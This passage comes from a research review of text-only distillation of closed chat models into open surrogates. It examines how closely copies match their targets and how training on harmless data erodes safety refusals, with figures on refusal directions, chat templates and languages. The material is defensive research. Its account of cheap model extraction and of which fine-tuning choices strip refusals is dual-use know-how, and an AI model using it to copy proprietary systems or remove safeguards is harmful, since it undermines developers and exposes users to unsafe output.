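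Some evidence supports the prediction about memorising. The team compared how the target and the surrogates ranked the likeliest next tokens. The imitation surrogate's rank correlation with the target fell from 0.78 on training prompts to 0.27 on new ones, while LoRD's fell only from 0.88 to 0.64. But the starting model, without any training, scored 0.68 on the new prompts, more than either surrogate, and the two surrogates were equally close to the target by another measure of distance.

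Ten of the twelve datasets test only ability: translation, summarising, question answering, writing database code and turning data into sentences. The other two, SafeRLHF and DiaSafety, test alignment, with replies scored by Perspective API, which rates text for toxicity, insults, profanity and threats. On DiaSafety the toxicity score was 14.2 for the starting model, 8.3 after imitation and 6.5 after LoRD. LoRD had the better score on eight of the ten measures across the two datasets, but on SafeRLHF its profanity and severe toxicity scores were slightly worse than the starting model's.

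These results don't measure refusal, since a polite, complete answer to a dangerous request can get an excellent toxicity score. They also include no scores for the target, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so we can't tell whether the surrogates moved towards its level or past it. And the prompts came from safety datasets, whereas benign-only distillation uses ordinary requests. LoRD is evidence that a copier can obtain narrow abilities with very few queries, but it doesn't show whether the copier also picks up the target's refusals.

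### Learning from the surrogate's own answers

Later methods keep LoRD's central idea of training the surrogate on feedback about its own answers. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the approach as generating answers with the current surrogate and deriving feedback on them from the target's text. Chi and colleagues get this feedback from a second model, a discriminator, which they train to score the target's answers above the surrogate's. The discriminator's score is the surrogate's reward, so the surrogate learns to write answers that are harder to tell from the target's.

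A toy experiment by the same team suggests how the discriminator method differs from imitation. The target was a distribution over ten outcomes with several peaks, and the surrogate could represent only one peak. Imitation spread the surrogate's probability over all the peaks, while the discriminator method concentrated it on a part of the target that the surrogate could reproduce well. If chat models behave the same way, imitation would tend to preserve a 3% refusal rate in the data, and the discriminator method might lose it.

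Chen and colleagues developed a faster method, SODA, which records the starting model's answer to each prompt once. After a short round of imitation, it trains the surrogate to prefer the target's answer to the recorded one. With GPT-5-Chat as the target and GPT-4o as judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 46.9 before training, 49.7 after imitation, 50.3 with the discriminator and 51.8 with SODA. The target scored 51.7. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SODA took about 4 hours and the discriminator method about 40. Replacing the recorded answers with fresh ones partway through made the results worse. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reuses the surrogate's older answers, but to steady the discriminator.

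SODA assumes that the target's answer is better than the starting model's, an assumption that becomes less reliable as starting models improve. If the starting model refuses a harmless question that the target answers, SODA also trains directly against the refusal by using it as the answer to avoid. Quality scores don't measure this effect. Imitation weakens the same refusal only indirectly, by making the target's words more likely.

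## How closely the surrogate matches the target

A surrogate can match its target in wording, in what it refuses, and in how it represents text internally. One kind of match doesn't guarantee another. A surrogate might copy the target's phrases and layout but answer requests that the target refuses, or it might refuse the same requests in different words. Researchers can compare wording and refusals using only the two models' replies. To compare internal representations, they need both models' activations, so they have to use an open model in place of the closed target.

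### Agreement that existed before training

Language models give similar answers to many questions even if none of them has learned from another, partly because they are often both right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, because both will be right on that many. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 25%. A surrogate that agrees with its target on 80% of questions may therefore have agreed with it nearly as often before it was trained on the target's answers.

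Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much distillation increases a student's agreement with its teacher. They trained small networks by probability distillation and compared each student with two controls. The first started from the same weights and learned from the same data in a different order, without any signal from the teacher. For the second, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which carries no information about what the teacher learned.

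A high match rate between student and teacher isn't proof of copying. In one experiment, the models learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The student's top prediction matched the teacher's 81.8% of the time and the twin's did so 75.4% of the time, so the teacher's signal added only 6.4 percentage points. In an image experiment, the student matched the teacher on 84.9% of test pictures and the twin on 84.7%. Better accuracy isn't proof of copying either. On photographs of house numbers, students reached 95.7% accuracy after learning from the uniform distribution and 95.4% after learning from the real teacher.

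When students did copy their teacher, they mostly copied its mistakes. In the Shakespeare experiment, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points on characters the teacher got wrong, but by only a little over 2 points on those it got right. This may be partly because two well-trained models already agree on most correct answers, which leaves less agreement to gain. These effect sizes won't carry over to a chat model copied through its text, but experiments on such a model still need controls.

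The most important control for a surrogate is the starting model before fine-tuning. It isn't quite enough, because fine-tuning on anyone's answers changes a model, for example by teaching it how long to make its answers. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) therefore adds a second control, a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with human-written answers.

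Another check is whether the surrogate has also become more similar to a model it never learned from. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents, which are models that complete tasks by calling software tools. After distillation, ordinary measures showed greater similarity to the teacher but also to an unrelated model, so they had partly picked up general improvement. The paper's own measure, which leaves out steps that the task requires, showed greater similarity only to the teacher. To cancel a flight, for example, every successful model has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. Agreement on such optional steps is better evidence of a common source. Similarly, if nearly every model refuses a request, a refusal by both the surrogate and the target is very weak evidence that they match.

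### Wording in a medical surrogate

Jahan and Sun tested benign-only distillation directly by training a surrogate on 25,000 of Meditron-7B's answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, at an estimated cost of $12, and included the starting model as a baseline. They call the starting model "base", by which they mean that they hadn't yet tuned it, so we can't be sure whether it had only been pretrained.

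They then gave new benign medical questions to all three models and compared the answers in pairs. (They put the number of questions at 300 in one place and 1,000 in another.) They used four measures:

- BERTScore matches each token in one answer with the most similar token in the other, so it gives credit for synonyms.
- Cosine similarity turns each answer into a single list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the two lists.
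- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order.
- Token overlap measures how many tokens the two answers share.

| Pair | BERTScore | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and target | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Starting model and target | 0.50 | 0.32 | not given | not given |
| Surrogate and starting model | 0.54 | 0.51 | not given | 0.21 |

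According to BERTScore, training moved the surrogate away from the target. Cosine similarity rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, and the surrogate was still most similar to the model it started as. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the surrogate achieves "strong fidelity on benign inputs". Jahan and Sun also write that the surrogate matches the target's medical reasoning, but they don't report how many medical questions either model answers correctly.

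Two rows of the table may be swapped. In their discussion, Jahan and Sun give 0.54, 0.51 and 0.21 as the surrogate's similarity to the target, but the table gives these numbers for the surrogate and the starting model. They also report a "fidelity" of about 0.54 by BERTScore and 0.30 by ROUGE-L in their tests with different amounts of training data. If the rows are swapped, training raised BERTScore from 0.50 to 0.54 and cosine similarity from 0.32 to 0.51, which would be a real move towards the target. The text beside the table describes the rows as printed, but it would be surprising if a model shared so little wording with the target after training that brought its loss down to 0.15. On either reading, "strong fidelity" overstates the similarity.

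More training data did not clearly bring the surrogate's wording closer to the target's. BERTScore was 0.537 with 5,000 pairs and 0.541 with 25,000, and it varied by about as much (a standard deviation of 0.0045) when Jahan and Sun repeated the training with different random seeds.

A BERTScore of 0.42 or 0.54 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Yang and colleagues compared 18 models and model settings with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got BERTScores between 0.89 and 0.95. Even GPT-5, which comes from a different company and had one of the styles least similar to Claude's, scored 0.89. Jahan and Sun probably used a version of the measure with a different scale, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

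*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) gives clearer evidence that distillation can bring a student's answers closer to its teacher's. Each student came from the same model family as its teacher and was trained with LoRA on only the teacher's text. Similarity in meaning rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama pair. Most of the similarity was there before training, as in the Shakespeare experiment.

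Hasan also turned fidelity into a guessing game. A judge model from another family sees two replies to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, and has to pick the teacher's. Hasan kept only the judgements that stayed the same when the replies changed places. The judge's "advantage" is the distance between its accuracy and the 50% it would get by guessing:

advantage = |accuracy − 1/2|.

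For the Qwen pair, the judge's advantage over chance fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 after it, so the judge went from being right about 66% of the time to about 58%. The remaining clues were mostly in style and formatting, in technical subjects, and in prompts that Hasan had deliberately distorted. The game tests for any difference the judge can notice, whereas a similarity score tests only for the differences its designer had in mind. But the result depends on the judge, and a better one might still pick out the teacher easily. Some of Hasan's prompts were on the boundary of what is safe, so the experiment didn't use only benign prompts.

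### Verdicts on fifty harmful requests

To test safety, Jahan and Sun wrote 50 harmful medical requests in ten categories and sent them to all three models. They used LLaMA Guard 8B, a safety classifier, to label each reply safe or unsafe. They also reported how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of refusing.

| Model | Unsafe replies (of 50) | Failures to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 33 | 14% |
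| Starting model | 23 | 78% |
| Surrogate | 43 | 94% |

The surrogate did worse than both other models on both measures. These totals don't show whether two models gave unsafe replies to the same requests, but Jahan and Sun also counted how often the classifier gave each pair of models the same verdict. The surrogate and the target got the same verdict 40 times out of 50.

The two models got different verdicts on ten requests, and the surrogate gave exactly ten more unsafe replies than the target. The surrogate must therefore have been unsafe and the target safe on all ten, since any case of the opposite kind would have made the gap smaller than ten. It follows that both models were unsafe on 33 requests, and that the surrogate was safe on only 7 of the 17 requests where the target was safe.

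A raw count of 40 out of 50 flatters the surrogate, because two models that are both unsafe most of the time will often get the same verdict by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the surrogate and the target,

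p_e = 0.86 × 0.66 + 0.14 × 0.34 = 0.615,

κ = (0.80 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) = 0.48.

The first product is the chance that both replies are unsafe, and the second is the chance that both are safe. The same steps give the figures for the other pairs.

| Pair | Shared verdicts | Both unsafe | Both safe | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and target | 40 | 33 | 7 | 30.8 | 0.48 |
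| Target and starting model | 34 | 20 | 14 | 24.4 | 0.38 |
| Surrogate and starting model | 28 | 22 | 6 | 23.6 | 0.17 |

On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". By this standard, the surrogate agreed moderately with its target and hardly at all with the model it was built from.

The surrogate and the target got different verdicts on 10 requests, the target and the starting model on 16, and the surrogate and the starting model on 22. Jahan and Sun conclude that the surrogate differs more from the target and from the starting model than those two differ from each other, but by their own counts this is true only of the starting model.

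Training raised the number of requests on which the surrogate's verdict matched the target's from 34 to 40, out of 50. The whole improvement came from the 33 requests where the target was unsafe. The starting model was unsafe on 20 of these, and the surrogate was unsafe on all 33. On the 17 requests where the target was safe, the number of matches fell from 14 to 7, so the overall improvement isn't evidence that the surrogate learned any of the target's caution.

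The surrogate had become unsafe on nearly every request, which is a simpler explanation for this result than the copying of mistakes that Mason-Williams and colleagues found. A model that was unsafe on every request would share 33 verdicts with this target without having copied anything, and its kappa would be zero.

The surrogate gave safe replies to seven of the 50 requests, and the target was also safe on all seven. If the surrogate's safe replies had fallen at random among the requests, this would happen only about once in 5,000 tries. But the starting model was also safe on six of the seven. The most likely explanation is that some requests tend to get a safe reply from any model, or that the surrogate kept a little of the starting model's caution. The surrogate therefore learned at most one safe reply from the target, and that one could easily be luck.

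Fifty requests is a small sample, but it's large enough for some conclusions. All ten disagreements between surrogate and target went the same way, which would happen about once in 500 tries if the two were equally safe, so the surrogate was less safe than its target by this classifier's standard. The kappa estimate rose from 0.38 to 0.48, but each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.13 to 0.15, so we can't be confident that there was any real increase.

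Results from smaller training sets support the same conclusion. The surrogate gave 34 unsafe replies after training on 1,000 pairs from one medical dataset, PubMedQA. It gave 38 after training on 5,000 pairs from the full mixture and 43 after 10,000, the same as after 25,000. Training on more than 20,000 pairs from another dataset, MedQA, led to 42. All these counts are above the target's 33, whereas a surrogate that was becoming a faithful copy would have moved from the starting model's 23 towards 33 and stopped there. The higher counts are easier to explain if training on benign answers weakened the starting model's own caution than if the surrogate was learning how the target treats harmful requests.

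### Refusals that count as unsafe

The refusal figures don't fit well with the classifier's verdicts. A failure rate of 14% means that the target refused 43 of the 50 requests, but the classifier labelled 33 of its replies unsafe. At least 26 replies (43 + 33 − 50) must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe. A reply can be both, for instance if it declines and then gives the dangerous information anyway, but it's hard to believe that more than half of the replies did this.

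Jahan and Sun print five shortened replies from the target as examples of its refusals and warnings. They're mostly warnings that something is dangerous or unethical, or general statements about a drug, and none is a plain refusal. Perhaps the team counted a warning as a refusal, while the classifier flagged whatever information came with it. This is a guess, because they don't explain how they decided which replies were refusals.

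How closely the surrogate matched the target depends heavily on the measure used. The two matched on 80% of the requests according to the classifier's verdicts. According to the refusal counts, the target refused 43 of the 50 requests and the surrogate refused 3, so they made the same decision on at most 10 requests, or 20%. The refusal counts are less trustworthy, but they are more relevant to whether a surrogate refuses what its target refuses. They indicate that this surrogate copied almost none of the target's refusals.

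Meditron-7B is a weak test of whether safety can pass from a target to a surrogate, because the classifier found two-thirds of Meditron's replies unsafe. A commercial model that refuses nearly every harmful request would have far more safe behavior to copy. The experiment is good evidence that a surrogate can end up less safe than both its target and its starting model, but much weaker evidence about how well refusals would transfer from a target that refuses consistently.

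A future experiment could avoid some of these problems by comparing refusals request by request and repeating each request several times. Rath shows why repetition matters, using multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the right answer is "unknown", which Rath treats as a refusal. Rath ran the same unmodified models more than once with different random seeds and counted how often a refusal turned into a stereotyped answer. This happened to fewer than 1% of refusals for the two models that refused most reliably, but to 27% for OLMo-2-1B. If a researcher ran OLMo-2-1B once as the target and once as its own "surrogate", the second run would seem to have lost over a quarter of the refusals.

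Two models with the same total refusal rate can refuse different questions. In a simulation, Rath moved 5% of a model's refusals to different questions while keeping the total the same. The two summary scores detected the change in 10% and 13% of trials, while two question-by-question measures detected it in 95% and 99%. If a target and its surrogate each refuse 90% of harmful requests, it matters whether they are dangerous on the same remaining 10%.

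A match on one kind of safe behaviour doesn't imply a match on another either. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained one version of the open model Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when making decisions at work, and another to avoid them. Student models trained on the two versions' answers to the same science questions then differed in how they made such decisions. But the students did not differ consistently on two benchmarks of harmful requests.

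This result doesn't prove that refusals fail to transfer, because the two teachers hardly differed in what they refused, unlike the altered models of König and colleagues. The teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the requests on one benchmark and with 30.7% and 31.4% on the other, so the students had little difference to copy.

### Internal representations

The third kind of match concerns what happens inside the two models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measure it by checking whether both models treat the same prompts as similar to each other. They studied whether weaknesses found in one model carry over to another, but their measure uses only benign prompts.

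It works as follows:

1. Feed a large set of prompts to a model and record its activations at the last token of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. Each prompt now corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.
2. For each prompt, find the *k* other prompts whose points are closest, and draw an arrow from the prompt to each of them. Call the full set of arrows G.
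3. Do the same with the second model to get another set of arrows, G′.
4. Divide the number of arrows that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

Suppose there are four prompts, about boiling rice, baking bread, mortgages and pensions, and *k* is 1. In the first model, rice and bread are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are mortgages and pensions, which gives four arrows. The second model has the same arrows, except that the one from pensions goes to bread instead of mortgages. The models share three arrows out of five different arrows in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

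The measure compares only which points are neighbors in each model's space, not how far apart they are. Researchers can therefore use it on models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating or enlarging one model's space doesn't change the result.

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from the Alpaca dataset and set *k* to 100. They distilled three teachers into students from other model families. Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, and Llama-3.2 3B learned from an undistilled Qwen-2.5 7B. All the students had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The researchers then trained each student for one epoch on its teacher's answers to Alpaca's 52,000 benign prompts.

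The training data also contained 5,120 refusals, about 9% of the total. Before training the student, the team sent it 512 harmful requests and collected ten refusals of each. They added these refusals because fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards. The teacher contributed only answers to benign prompts, but the added refusals mean this wasn't strictly benign-only distillation.

Similarity rose for all three pairs. Gemma and Qwen gained the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. The Gemma and Qwen models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose mostly early in training and then levelled off. The team rarely found a similarity above 0.5 when they compared 20 open models with one another, so 0.42 is fairly high.

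Chance can't explain these values. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), raw scores for the similarity of representations can be above zero even when two models have nothing in common, so researchers need to correct for this. The correction should be small for the neighbour measure, because two random lists of 100 neighbours out of 9,999 would share about one prompt, a similarity of about 0.005. The starting value of 0.28 is a much more important baseline, since it is two-thirds of the final value.

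Distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family left their similarity almost unchanged. The team suggests that the student's capacity limits how far its representations can move towards the teacher's. They also note that small models in a family often learn from the larger ones or from the same data, which would leave less to gain from distillation.

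There are three reasons to be cautious about the increases between families. First, the 10,000 prompts used for the measurement came from the 52,000 the students had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also became more similar on new prompts. This matters because the imitation surrogate of Liang and colleagues matched its target's token rankings much better on training prompts than on new ones. Second, the team doesn't report a control student trained on the same prompts with another model's answers. Some of the increase might come from training on Alpaca prompts, regardless of which model answered them. The ordinary measures of Yang and colleagues also showed increased similarity to a model that wasn't the teacher. Third, the experiment covered only three pairs, each trained once with a single set of training settings.

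Even if the whole increase came from the teacher, it wouldn't show that the students had copied any refusals. Angell and colleagues chose benign prompts so that the measure would be independent of any mechanism for refusing. From that measure, we can learn that the two models group recipes and tax questions in similar ways, but not how either responds to a dangerous request.

Two models can have a similarity of 1 on this measure and still differ in whether they refuse harmful requests. For example, someone could take two identical copies of a model that refuses such requests and retrain only the last fifth of the layers in one of them until it complies. The measure uses activations from before those layers, so the similarity between the two copies would still be exactly 1. Conversely, two models with quite different representations may both have learned to refuse the same requests.

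The refusals in the training data were the student's own, so if a distilled student had refused the same harmful requests as its teacher, the natural explanation would be that it had practised its old refusals during training. The team doesn't report a request-by-request comparison of the two models' refusals before and after distillation, which would be needed to tell whether the student had learned any from the teacher.

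## What happens to the refusals the open model already had

Angell and colleagues mixed refusals into their training data, but most people who build surrogates don't. Benign-only distillation trains the starting model on thousands of requests with hardly any refusals. A model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests often refuses fewer of them after this training, even though none of the training examples was harmful.

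### Erosion from harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on benign data weakened the refusals of two models that had refused nearly all harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca data, the share of replies scoring 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst-affected categories.

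Alpaca's answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so training Llama on them was in effect text-only distillation of a closed model, although the team was studying how customers adapt chat models. But people wrote Dolly's answers, and training on those also raised the rates, to 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a model's refusals even when none of the training answers come from a target model.

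Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful-compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6% to 75%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7% to 64%. The test was HEx-PHI, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose updates conflicted least with safety still raised Llama's rate to 53% or 67%, depending on how the researchers measured conflict.

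These figures probably overstate the loss in a typical surrogate, because the training also badly damaged the models' abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, when guessing gives 25%. A copier would have no use for such a model, and the paper's LoRA runs are closer to what copiers do. With 100 examples, LoRA left both models' refusals intact. With 5,000, Llama's harmful-compliance rate reached 45% while its MMLU score fell by only three points, but Qwen's harmful-compliance rate rose to just 9%.

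The way researchers count refusals can also exaggerate a loss. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for stock phrases undercounts refusals after fine-tuning, because the model may now decline in a different style. This is one reason most of these experiments use a language model as the judge.

### Why refusals are easy to disturb

The training loss covers only answers to benign prompts, so training does nothing to preserve the model's existing refusals of harmful requests. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, an update that improves its answers about cookery may also change its answers about poisons.

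The first word of a reply often settles whether it will be a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measures the balance at that point with a margin,

m = (score of the likeliest refusal word) − (score of the likeliest compliant word),

where the scores are the model's raw token scores. If m is positive, the model leans towards refusing. Suppose m is 1 for one harmful request, 4 for another and −6 for a harmless question, and that training raises the compliant words by 2 on every prompt. The margins become −1, 2 and −8. The model now leans towards answering the first harmful request, but its behaviour on the harmless question is practically the same, so a test on benign prompts would show nothing wrong.

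Refusal also depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the evidence comes from 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The basic idea is to compare a layer's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

r = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts).

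This r is the refusal direction. The further an activation lies along it, the more the model tends to refuse. The link is causal, since adding the direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse even harmless instructions.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for recognising harmful requests. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although the directions share a common core. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model can't do.

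Refusal is similarly concentrated in the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* estimates how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. About 49% of the measured sensitivity lay along the strongest direction in each block of weights, compared with 27% for answering science questions. A behaviour that depends on so few directions is easier to disrupt by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several overlapping explanations, including that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, and that a model tends to slip back towards what it learned in pretraining.

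Benign training seems to override the tendency to refuse without erasing it. The researchers read off which words each layer of the fine-tuned Llama model favoured. Refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. The paper locates the fault in the last layer, because copying that layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original margin. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model does very little between its last layer and the choice of a word, so copying those activations would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred.

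The ease of repair is better evidence that the knowledge survives. After training on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the harmful-compliance rate back to 0%. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Ten examples can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so it must still have been able to recognise them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also supports the general account. Its method preserves the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning, and it kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did when they were trained on school mathematics.

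### Chat templates

A chat template marks the user's and the assistant's turns in a prompt. Budathoki and colleagues tested whether using one during distillation affects the student's refusals. They distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller models of the same families, which had already learned to refuse. The training data were 11,435 benign instructions from Dolly. They trained one version of each student with its chat template and another on plain text without these markers. All the main tests used the chat template.

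Gemma's harmful-compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16% to 51% with the chat template and reached 19% without it. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose from 12% to 40% with the template and reached 30% without it. Qwen's rate on HarmBench rose from 18% to 31% with the template and did not change without it. Each benchmark has its own judge model.

The Gemma and Llama figures are the two largest increases of the twelve. On the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, chat formatting also raised every rate, but none went above 11%. Llama's rise to 30% without chat formatting may be a fluke, because with two other distillation losses the rate was about 12.5%, almost exactly where it started. With chat formatting, the rate rose to about 26.5% under those losses, so the evidence that the chat template causes harm is stronger than the evidence for how much harm it causes.

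Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause. They checked this by giving the teacher and the student different formats, with these harmful-compliance rates (in percent):

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | none | 26.7 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
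| Plain | Plain | 27.4 | 29.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain | Chat | 26.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 19.6 |

The large increases all occur when teacher and student use the same format, usually chat. When the student used a chat template and the teacher used plain text, rates rose by only one to two points. Those students should have become much less safe if the student's format were the main cause. The paper also calls matched chat formatting the primary source of the loss, which fits the numbers better than its claim about the student's format.

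It isn't clear why matching the formats should matter so much. The team suggests that chat markers are closely tied to learned refusals, and that repeated benign answers in that format weaken the tie. If so, the student's format alone should cause most of the damage. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher in a different format and so changes less in every respect. Ability scores for the mismatched students would help to settle this, but the comparison includes only safety scores.

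The plain-text students also look safer in the main tests than they are, because those tests used a format they had not trained on. On SORRY-Bench in plain text, Gemma's compliance rate was 20% before distillation, 41% for the student trained in plain text and 72% for the one trained with the chat template. For Qwen, the rates were 45%, 58% and 54%, so the plain-text student complied most often.

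Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, had already found this pattern without a teacher. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on school mathematics and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests, with GPT-4 as judge. With a basic chat template in both training and testing, the share of replies with the highest harm score rose from 2.8% to 11%. When they used Meta's recommended safety prompt, which asks the model to answer safely, in both training and testing, the share rose from 0% to 18%. When they added the safety prompt only after training, the share was 1%, and the model kept most of its improvement in mathematics. They recommend this last approach to developers who want to keep a model safe. Because a surrogate's refusal rate can also depend on the prompt format, measuring it in a single format isn't enough.

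Budathoki and colleagues also compared the refusal direction in the trained student with the one in the original student. After training with chat formatting, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, where 1 means no change. After training with plain text, it was 0.97 or above. This suggests that chat-format training changes how a model represents harmful requests, whereas *When Safety Routing Breaks* found the representations largely intact.

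There are two reasons to doubt that the shift explains the lost refusals. First, the team calculated the direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones from Dolly, the students' training dataset. If training changed how a student represents Dolly prompts, the direction would move even if its representation of harmful prompts stayed the same. Second, unless the result was a fluke, the plain-text Llama student became much more compliant on HarmBench although its direction hardly changed. An intervention gives more direct evidence of a causal role. Adding the original refusal direction to the plain-text students reduced harmful compliance in all three families, for example from 15% to 5% for Llama, but the test used only 40 prompts.

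These students learned partly from their teachers' token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide, so the effects may be larger or smaller when a student learns from text alone.

### Uneven effects across models and languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied text-only training in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. Their data are close to those of benign-only distillation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and the team checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into eight other languages. The team used LoRA to fine-tune six small, open, instruction-tuned models and tested them on SORRY-Bench.

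After training on the English data, the harmful-compliance rate on English prompts rose from 30% to 66% for Gemma-3-1B and from 35% to 38% for Llama-3.2-1B. It barely changed for the larger Gemma-3-4B. For Qwen3-0.6B it fell from 83% to 70%, but that model also answered fewer harmless requests, so it had probably become worse at answering in general. Benign training doesn't always weaken refusals, and its effect can differ greatly between models from the same family.

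Gemma-3-1B answered 77% of the English harmful prompts after training on the data in Hindi, compared with 66% after training on the same data in English. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 51% and 38%. Testing only in English can also miss lost refusals in other languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B answered four times as many Portuguese harmful requests as before, although its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages. Gentler training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Gemma-3-1B still answered 44% of the harmful prompts after gentler training on the English data, down from 66%.

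The team also measured how far training moved the models' internal boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. English data moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the versions trained on English often stayed closest to their original compliance rates. In the two Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in harmful compliance. This is another reason not to use a change in the refusal direction to measure how many refusals a surrogate has lost.

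### Adding the target's refusals

Training on the target's replies to harmful requests as well doesn't always preserve the open model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a collection for testing whether models behave safely. They used LoRA to train three open models on the replies and tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers.

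The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column in each group comes from a second experiment in which the team kept only o1-mini's simple refusals.

| Starting model | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: all replies | Unsafe: simple refusals | Maths: before | Maths: all replies | Maths: simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
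| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

The target gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts, but none of the students moved towards that figure after training on all its replies. Gemma and Qwen again became less safe when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. The repeats did not reproduce Llama's increase in unsafe replies, so it is more accurate to say that Llama failed to improve. Full fine-tuning gave Gemma a similar result, 19.8%, so LoRA wasn't the problem. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

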